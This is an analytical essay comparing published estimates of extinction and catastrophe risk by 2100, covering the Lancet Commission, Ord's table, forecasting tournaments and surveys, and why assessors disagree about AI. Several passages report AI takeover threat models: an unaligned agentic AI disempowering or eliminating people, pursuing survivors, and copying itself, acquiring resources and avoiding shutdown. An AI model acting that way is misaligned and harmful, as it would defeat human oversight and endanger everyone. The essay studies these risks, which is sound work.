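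The commission arranges the threats in a pyramid. Nuclear conflict and "malicious use" of AI are at the top, as the two threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. The middle level contains 15 threats that could each cause more than a billion DALYs. The base contains a further 314 risks and contributing factors, according to Star.gr's *17 Μεγάλες Απειλές Για Την Ανθρωπότητα*, a Greek news report.

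The 15 threats in the middle are a mixture of diseases, habits and social conditions:

- naturally occurring pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, poor mental health, high blood pressure and unhealthy ageing;
- obesity, smoking, high alcohol use and childhood malnutrition;
- income inequality, low educational attainment and declining aid for health;
- climate change, air pollution and conventional war.

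Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), an Argentine report on the findings, explains that the commission left ischaemic heart disease and several cancers off its list, though they are major causes of ill health, because governments already spend heavily on them. It left off asteroids and supervolcanoes because they did not meet its tests for probability and for what policy could achieve.

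Rough arithmetic supports the decision on asteroids. If 9 billion people are alive with an average of 45 healthy years ahead of them, extinction would mean losing about 405 billion DALYs. The chance of a 3 km asteroid impact in 75 years is about 7.5 in a million, so the expected loss would be about 3 million DALYs even if the impact killed everyone. Supervolcanoes are a closer case. With a 0.5% chance of a supereruption over the same period, the expected loss would reach a billion DALYs if the eruption killed about 4.4 billion people, which is within RAND's range for deaths.

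AI doesn't clearly meet the commission's own criteria either. HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026) says a catastrophic threat was supposed to have enough data for a model. But El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* reports that the commission relied on qualitative work and expert judgement for AI and nuclear war because it lacked historical data. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an earlier description of the project from the American think tank CSIS, called malicious use a "wildcard". There are good reasons to include a danger that might kill everyone, but AI's place at the top of the pyramid is based on a different kind of evidence from the entries below it.

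### Loss of control under the heading of malicious use

The commission's label for AI doesn't fit everything it covers. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, an American news report, lists the design of biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons, and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. It then quotes the commission's "final pathway", loss of control over "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", in which an AI system adopts intermediate goals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people.

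Misuse requires someone who intends harm, but a system could escape control even if everyone involved meant well. Infobae describes how failures could also cascade without malice through hospitals and essential services that depend on AI. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, for example if someone deliberately releases a system with destructive goals and then cannot stop it. But a health minister who read only the heading might conclude that the answer is to catch criminals and terrorists, which would not prevent a well-meaning developer's mistake.

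The label also makes the commission's finding hard to compare with other assessments, whose headings cover different dangers. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Ord's estimate for AI covers only systems whose goals conflict with ours, and he puts biological attacks under engineered pandemics.

Infobae reports that the commission's warning isn't about everyday use of AI or automation in general. Job losses could still affect income inequality, which has its own entry.

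### What 10.4 billion lost years means

CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts the potential loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years. Infobae gives higher figures for three other threats and a lower one for climate change.

| Threat | Healthy years at stake by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | Up to 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
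| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | About 10.4 billion |
| Climate change (1.8°C of warming instead of 4.4°C) | 1.89 billion |

The figure for obesity is uncertain, because CNN says the losses from AI are about the same as those from obesity. The larger figure may include other risks. El Espectador says the largest preventable burden comes from a group of risks that combines high body weight with poor diet and lack of exercise.

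The 10.4 billion DALYs for AI must already include a probability, since certain extinction would amount to hundreds of billions. On the assumptions used above for asteroids, 10.4 billion is about 2.6% of the loss from extinction. The commission could get that result if the chance of extinction were 3% in its bad future and 0.4% in its good one, or if a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity were 26 percentage points more likely in the bad future. Readers can't tell from the number of DALYs alone which of these the commission had in mind.

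If AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone and no policy could change that, a measure of preventable harm would give AI a score of zero, because the two futures it compares would be equally dangerous. This is reasonable for a government deciding what to do next, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is low.

DALYs also leave out people who would never be born, so extinction counts as only ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity. A 2.6% chance of extinction would matter far more than any amount of obesity to someone who shares Ord's concern for humanity's long-term potential. Someone who thinks health policy should serve people who exist, or soon will, could reasonably put obesity first.

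The commission warns against treating its figures as a ranking. Its climate change figure reflects mainly extreme heat and air pollution, and it could not fully measure the effects of drought, lost harvests and migration. So AI's figure, though about five and a half times as large, doesn't show that AI is more dangerous. In the comparison with obesity, the AI figure is the less certain one, because researchers have long records of what excess weight does to people, while CNN reports a "wide divergence" between forecasters on AI.

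The commission consulted both superforecasters and specialists about AI. Its agreement with a tournament that also relied on superforecasters is therefore only partly independent evidence.

### Ord's table

The best-known comparison is probably Ord's in *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. For a slow process such as climate change, he estimated the chance of reaching the point of no return within that time.

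| Hazard | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
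| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

The estimates for natural hazards have the firmest basis, because Ord could draw on impact rates, eruption records and how long humanity has survived. RAND's figures imply a 0.67% chance of a supereruption in a century, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 implies a judgement that only about one supereruption in 67 would destroy humanity's potential.

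Ord's estimate for AI rests on much less evidence. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he explained it as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that we then lose control of our future. Surveys of AI researchers gave some support to the first number, but the second is a judgement about an event that has never happened. If the second number were 2%, the estimate would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, below his estimate for engineered pandemics but still well above the one for nuclear war.

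Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. That gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so by his estimates AI might not be the greatest risk. The range for nuclear war, 0.03% to 0.3%, is entirely below AI's.

Ord also assumed that people would respond to the growing dangers, and said his estimates would have been substantially higher if efforts had stayed at their 2020 level. This makes the table harder to use for setting budgets. A hazard may have a low estimate because it is mild or because he expected governments to deal with it, and it would be safe to spend less only if the hazard is mild.

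In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord described how the risks had changed but did not publish a new table, so the 1 in 10 for AI that people still quote dates from before ChatGPT. He thought climate risk had fallen, because the highest emissions paths had become less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For AI he saw changes in both directions. He found it somewhat encouraging that language models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, but companies had begun to race each other.

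Critics mainly object that the numbers look more solid than they are. Beard and colleagues gave individual opinion a low grade, especially for how it handles uncertainty. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord offers too little evidence for several estimates, including the one for engineered pandemics. Ord defends using numbers on the grounds that words such as "small" or "serious" would hide his view and make it harder to criticise. This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but it doesn't make them reliable enough to rank risks whose estimates are close.

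### Catastrophe and extinction in the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately for each hazard. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
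| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, while the experts considered the AI catastrophe more likely. Both groups ranked AI first for extinction risk. The superforecasters thought AI about 5.1 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and the experts about 5.5 times, although the experts' estimates for both risks were seven or eight times higher.

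Forecasters considered extinction less likely from nuclear war than from AI because they expected nuclear war to leave survivors more often. Unlike a nuclear winter, an AI system trying to kill everyone might pursue the survivors.

The groups disagreed most about engineered pathogens. The experts' figures imply that 1 in 3 catastrophes caused by engineered pathogens would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 80 for the superforecasters. As a result, experts ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, while superforecasters ranked them below. RAND's scenario team could not settle the same question.

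Both groups considered natural causes very unlikely to end humanity. They put the chance of extinction from natural pathogens at 0.01% or less, and from other natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.004%. The two groups agreed almost exactly on the second estimate because the geological and astronomical evidence left little room for disagreement.

In the experts' columns, the figures for AI come from AI experts, those for nuclear war from nuclear experts, and those for pathogens from biosecurity experts. As with the 2026 Delphi panel, each figure may therefore be too high, possibly by different amounts. The gap between the experts' figures for catastrophe from AI (12%) and from nuclear war (8%) might reflect a difference between the two professions. The superforecasters answered all the questions, so their ranking of the risks at least comes from one group of people.

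### An older survey and a public statement

The same reversal appeared 14 years before the tournament, in the 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks and published the median estimates for events before 2100.

| Cause | At least a billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
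| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |

Survey respondents ranked AI above the other three risks for extinction, but below engineered pandemics and nuclear war for a billion deaths. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which few assessors now discuss, tied with AI at 5% for extinction. Respondents also gave AI 5% for a billion deaths, which taken literally means that any AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Few assessors would accept that today, since people could use AI to cause a limited disaster such as a pandemic. The survey was informal, and its respondents were attending a conference on catastrophe, so they are unlikely to be typical even of researchers.

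The best-known public comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but it gives no estimates of these risks. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement is good evidence that many prominent people in the field took the danger seriously. It doesn't rank AI above or below the other two. A signatory might have thought extinction from AI much less likely than a pandemic but still worth similar attention because the outcome would be worse. The wording also compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, so it isn't evidence that the three are equally likely to end humanity.

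CNN reports that Anthropic warned in the documents for its 2026 share sale that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". Companies list many risks for investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is even weaker evidence of how AI compares with other hazards.

### Double counting

All these comparisons treat hazards as separate rows, but one event, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, can belong to two of them. If A is a catastrophe that AI helps to cause and B is a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, the chance of at least one is

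P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The tournament's experts gave 12% for AI and 3% for engineered pathogens. If two of the three percentage points for pathogens were pandemics that AI helped to cause, and both groups of experts had counted them, adding the two figures would give 15%, but the true total would be 13%.

Even if assessors count the overlap only once, they must decide which risk to count it under. Superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance and AI catastrophe 2.1%. If a quarter of the nuclear risk came from wars that AI would start, for instance through a false warning, counting that share under AI would lower the nuclear figure to 3% and raise the AI figure to 3.1%. AI would then rank first, even though the estimated likelihood of each event had not changed.

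For deciding what to prevent, the overlap belongs in both rows, because removing either AI or nuclear weapons would prevent those wars. In this example, removing AI would cut the risk by 3.1 points, removing nuclear weapons would cut it by 4, and removing both would cut it by 6.1 rather than 7.1. An assessor can therefore use overlapping rows to compare the benefits of two programmes, but shouldn't add the benefits together.

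The Lancet Commission's categories overlap in this way. Common Dreams lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI, and also quotes the commission naming "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" as a route to nuclear conflict. More ordinary threats overlap too. Obesity raises blood pressure, for example, and each has its own entry. Infobae notes that the risks overlap and can worsen one another. This is another reason not to treat the sum of the 17 figures as the total health at stake.

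Categories can also leave gaps. The pandemic entry in the list of 17 threats in Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* covers only "naturally occurring" pandemics. The commission puts AI-designed pathogens under AI, and pandemics engineered without AI have no entry of their own. The commission's figure for pandemics therefore excludes both kinds of engineered outbreak and doesn't measure the whole danger from disease.

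Ord's table has less overlap, because he limits the AI row to systems with conflicting goals. Adding his rows gives about 19%. Treating them as independent gives about 18%, which is lower because two catastrophes could then fall in the same century. His own total is 1 in 6, or about 17%. He explained that the numbers don't quite add up partly because an exact sum would suggest more precision than he had.

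### Which orderings hold

Ord and both groups in the tournament rank AI above asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards as a cause of extinction. This ordering can also be checked against how long humans have survived, from which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived a natural extinction rate below 1 in 87,000 a year. That rate allows at most about a 0.09% chance of extinction over 75 years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is more than four times that limit. But someone who agrees with Yann LeCun that the risk from AI is below 0.01% need not accept the ordering, because the true natural risk could be above or below that figure.

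AI also ranks above nuclear war as a cause of extinction in Ord's table, the 2008 survey and both columns of the tournament. The ordering depends more on the physical reasons for thinking that some people would survive a nuclear war than on evidence about AI. If new research showed that nuclear winter would last much longer or spread further, nuclear war might rank above AI. The Lancet Commission puts AI and nuclear war at the top of its pyramid and doesn't rank one above the other.

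For catastrophes that leave most people alive, whether AI or nuclear war ranks as the greater risk depends on who is asked. Analysts have a record of close calls for nuclear war but no comparable record for AI. The commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one every three years, and none led to war. Under the rule that Freitas-Groff applied to threatening inventions, this record implies roughly a 2.3% chance that the next close call leads to war, or about 0.8% a year, which is near Hellman's 1%. The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption and on what counts as a close call.

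All the sources with figures for both rate AI as more likely than engineered pandemics to cause extinction, though usually only two and a half to three times as likely. That difference is within Ord's own margin of error, and moving AI-assisted attacks from the AI row to the engineered pandemics row could close much of the gap. The superforecasters, however, thought AI was 38 times as likely to cause extinction.

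Assessments differ most on how AI compares with climate change. Ord considered AI 100 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, while the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked extreme weather above AI for severity over ten years. These views are compatible because a danger can do great damage every year and still be unlikely to end humanity.

The agreement on extinction is also weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests, because Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute and many of the tournament's experts would have known their work. The superforecasters, who are the best independent check on this group, still ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk but put the chance at less than half of one per cent.

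## Why do assessors disagree so widely about AI?

Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity differ by factors of hundreds or more. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because assessors ask about different outcomes and time periods. But people who answer the same question also disagree, even after weeks of studying each other's arguments.

### How much of a 26-fold gap disappears?

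In AI Impacts' latest survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at any time. Superforecasters in the forecasting tournament gave a figure 26 times lower, 0.38%, but they were estimating only the chance of extinction by 2100.

| Adjustment | Estimate | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| None (AI researchers in the survey) | 10% | – |
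| Limit the period to 100 years | About 8.9% | 1.1 |
| Count only extinction (AI experts in the tournament) | 3% | 3.0 |
| Ask superforecasters the same question | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The adjustment for time is a guess based on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which limiting the question to 100 years cut the mean by about a ninth. The adjustment for outcome is even rougher because it also switches from the survey's researchers to the tournament's AI experts, who answered two years earlier. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change of people or date. The last step is more reliable, since both groups answered the same question in the same tournament.

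About 73% of the percentage-point gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates disappears before the last step. Most of the gap remains when measured as a ratio, because the AI experts' estimate is still nearly eight times the superforecasters'. The percentage-point gap is more useful for calculating expected deaths, while the ratio better shows how differently the two groups see the danger.

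The estimates of AI experts and superforecasters also overlap, despite their different medians. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. Knowing that someone is an AI expert therefore tells you less about their estimate than the two medians suggest.

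People can also appear to disagree because they use words such as "low" and "high" for different probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate of AI doom was only 15%. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article from September 2026, describe the risk of a pandemic that kills most people as "low, if not zero", then cite Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Yet a sceptic in a Forecasting Research Institute study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

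### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed that study to find out why people disagree about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the study brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, whom the institute expected to put the chance above 10%.

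Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, when each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

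| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate itself changed few minds. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Misunderstanding is also unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's main arguments well.

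The groups nearly agreed on the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The question covered both a longer period and more outcomes, so the result doesn't show which of these narrowed the gap. The sceptics' 30% estimate was for any of these outcomes, not for extinction alone.

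The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not measure how much experts in general disagree. The study is more useful for showing which explanations of the disagreement fail.

### Questions that might have changed their minds

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. For each one, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The chance of catastrophe if it did not happen then follows from

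P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

where U is the catastrophe and C is the event. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of the event at 35%. If the event would raise their estimate to 28%, its absence must lower it to about 15.7%. A question is informative when both answers are reasonably likely and would lead to very different estimates.

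The project tested 37 questions drawn from about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates of catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to only 1% if it happened.

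Sceptics expect their estimates to change little, partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also expect a more than 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their average future estimate would then exceed 0.1%. The sceptics' small expected changes are therefore not evidence of stubbornness.

The groups would also be influenced by different people. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if respected safety researchers changed their minds, compared with 32% if they did not. The sceptics would be more influenced by other superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted person's change of mind would indicate surprising new information, though some participants may just follow their peers.

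Faster American economic growth by 2030 would not change the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. Real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change estimates more, especially among the sceptics. The attack on Hugging Face is relevant, but it doesn't settle the question about METR, which also requires an AI to be able to keep itself running and avoid shutdown.

### What each side assumes

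The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly this ability would give AI power. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still need people.

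The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many large animals. The sceptics also gave less weight to long theoretical arguments and thought some people would be very hard to kill, as RAND later argued in its scenario study.

The two groups also differed in how well they expected society to respond. Sceptics thought people would notice the dangers in time and improve the safeguards, while the concerned group feared that competition would make developers careless. Sceptics can cite OpenAI's later pauses in training, and the concerned group can cite Anthropic's later weakening of its promise to pause.

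Sceptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. To illustrate with invented figures, if extinction requires ten independent failures, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If survival instead requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

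These results happen to be close to the two groups' medians, but they depend heavily on the steps being independent. If a single cause determined whether all the steps succeeded or failed, the first risk would rise to 50% and the second would fall to 5%.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that some of the disagreement may come from how people treat their ignorance. He imagines a die with three of its six faces visible, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But the visible faces directly support only 1 in 6, and the chance could be as high as 4 in 6 if all the hidden faces have stars.

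Lohn divides an expert's view of AI risk into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The three add up to 100%, and the expert's probability of catastrophe is C ÷ (C + N).

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

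In this example, the two people see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn chose the figures to show that this is possible, and acknowledges that the real groups probably also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability. This would help show where experts disagree, but their answers would still be opinions. Combining them also creates new problems. For two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, Lohn's methods give a combined certainty from 3% to 32%, depending on how much of the remainder is ignorance and which formula the analyst uses.

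### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. A forecaster could justify one with similar past cases, a reliable model or a record of accurate predictions. They argue that human extinction from AI has no close precedent and no model as good as those for asteroid impacts. A good record in predicting elections is weak evidence of skill in predicting extinction.

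They also show how hard it is to detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. To have a 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster, a judge would need roughly

1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts

using a common scoring method based on logarithms. Another common method, the Brier score, would need about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore say 1% when the truth is one in a million and never be found out.

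This argument applies less well to high estimates. If 20 independent events each had a 20% chance, the chance that none happened would be about 1%, so a forecaster who habitually gave 20% to very rare events would soon look wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that this claim is itself a confident forecast, and that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Governments that leave AI unrestricted also expose people to a risk they may not have accepted.

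They prefer policies that help across a range of possible risks, much as RAND does. Their criticism is stronger against using a single figure to justify a costly law than against a modest research programme that would be worthwhile whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%.

They also think forecasts of AI progress are more useful, because judges can check them, as the institute did with the tournament's short-range questions.

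### Whose values, and which hazards?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to how researchers define existential risk. They say the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which treats the loss of vast future value as the worst outcome. That value often lies in a future where technology has transformed humanity. They argue that most people don't hold the ethical views behind this approach, and that the field is undemocratic when it claims to speak for humanity.

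The criticism applies well to Bostrom's scheme, with its ideal of "posthumanity", but less well to the tournament, which counted deaths and survivors. AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed in the tournament, so their values can't explain the whole gap. Someone can also oppose extinction simply because it would kill everyone alive. The Lancet Commission put AI at the top of its pyramid using a measure that gives no weight to people who would never be born.

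Wider consultation could help decide which outcomes matter and how much risk is acceptable, but it would be less useful for estimating how likely those outcomes are. A public vote might also neglect dangers that few people have heard of, which is a reason to combine consultation with specialist research.

Cremer and Kemp also think researchers study hazards too separately and pay too little attention to what makes societies vulnerable. An AI-assisted pandemic can be counted twice, once as an AI risk and once as a pandemic risk, which supports their view. Separate estimates are still useful for comparing specific measures, such as better control of AI models and better control of laboratories.

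In their 2021 version, Cremer and Kemp warned that existing approaches to existential risk might increase harm, and that exceptional measures against it have their own dangers. For instance, a government could use the threat of extinction to justify surveillance or emergency powers. This is a good reason to assess such measures as carefully as the risk itself, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

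### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Another common criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. The researchers presented AI's risks in different ways and then measured participants' concerns. Participants remained highly concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings.

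This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. It doesn't settle whether legislators or funders neglect present harms, because they must divide limited time and money between those harms and extinction risk. A foundation that spends $1 million on extinction research can't spend that money studying biased hiring software.

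Such displacement is hard to prove. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and copyright, for example, but that doesn't show that those subjects lost attention or money overall. A proper test would compare budgets, staff and laws before and after extinction became a prominent concern, and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### Who is asked, and who pays

Assessors draw on people with different training and interests.

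| Assessment | How people came to take part | Documented funding or interest |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey | They had published at leading AI conferences and chose to reply | They work in the field they are judging |
| Forecasting Research Institute's study | The institute recruited both sides for their views | Open Philanthropy paid for it and recommended some of the concerned group |
| RAND's 2024 assessment | RAND assigned researchers to hazards on a list from Congress | The US government commissioned it |
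| Lancet Commission | A medical journal convened 35 specialists | A chair directs a health metrics institute |
| AI developers' reports | Companies use their own staff and chosen outsiders | The companies earn money from the models |

Selection can strongly affect risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate among the 89 people surveyed at the Harvard event on AI risk was 70% afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder selection effect among AI researchers, since people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to enter the field. Critics who consider AI overhyped may also be less likely to spend months forecasting extinction, but nobody has measured how much this raises the estimates.

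The source of an assessment's funding doesn't reliably predict its conclusion. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, paid for a study in which half the participants were sceptics. OpenAI gave its own model, GPT-6 Astra, the highest danger rating for cyberattacks.

The public dispute in September 2026 was often about motives and history. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said they help leading AI companies recruit (*How AI could put humanity at risk*, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times). They may help with recruitment, but that would not show that the arguments are wrong. Jacob Coxon is a counterexample to the idea that only people with a stake in the companies give such warnings. He resigned from Anthropic because he thought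 AI companies were acting irresponsibly, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

Two other critics told Broad and Metz that the fear came before the evidence. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, said many thinkers interpret every event through a story they have told for over a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, said the debate's framework predates the rise of modern neural networks. Their criticism is a good reason to check whether people who hold the fear would accept evidence against it. Some of the concerned forecasters did say what would reassure them, such as respected safety researchers changing their minds.

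James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, explained the disagreement more generally by saying that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. He compared cars with aeroplanes, which seem more dangerous than they are. Researchers can correct that impression by counting deaths, but they can't do so for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. People could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk because AI is new.

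Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said he would worry far more about an escaped virus killing millions than an escaped AI. Viruses, unlike AI, have caused such disasters before. But the comparison leaves out the possibility of an AI helping someone make the virus, which is one of the more plausible routes to mass death according to many security assessments. Coxon admitted he finds it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity, and sceptics have good reason to ask for them.
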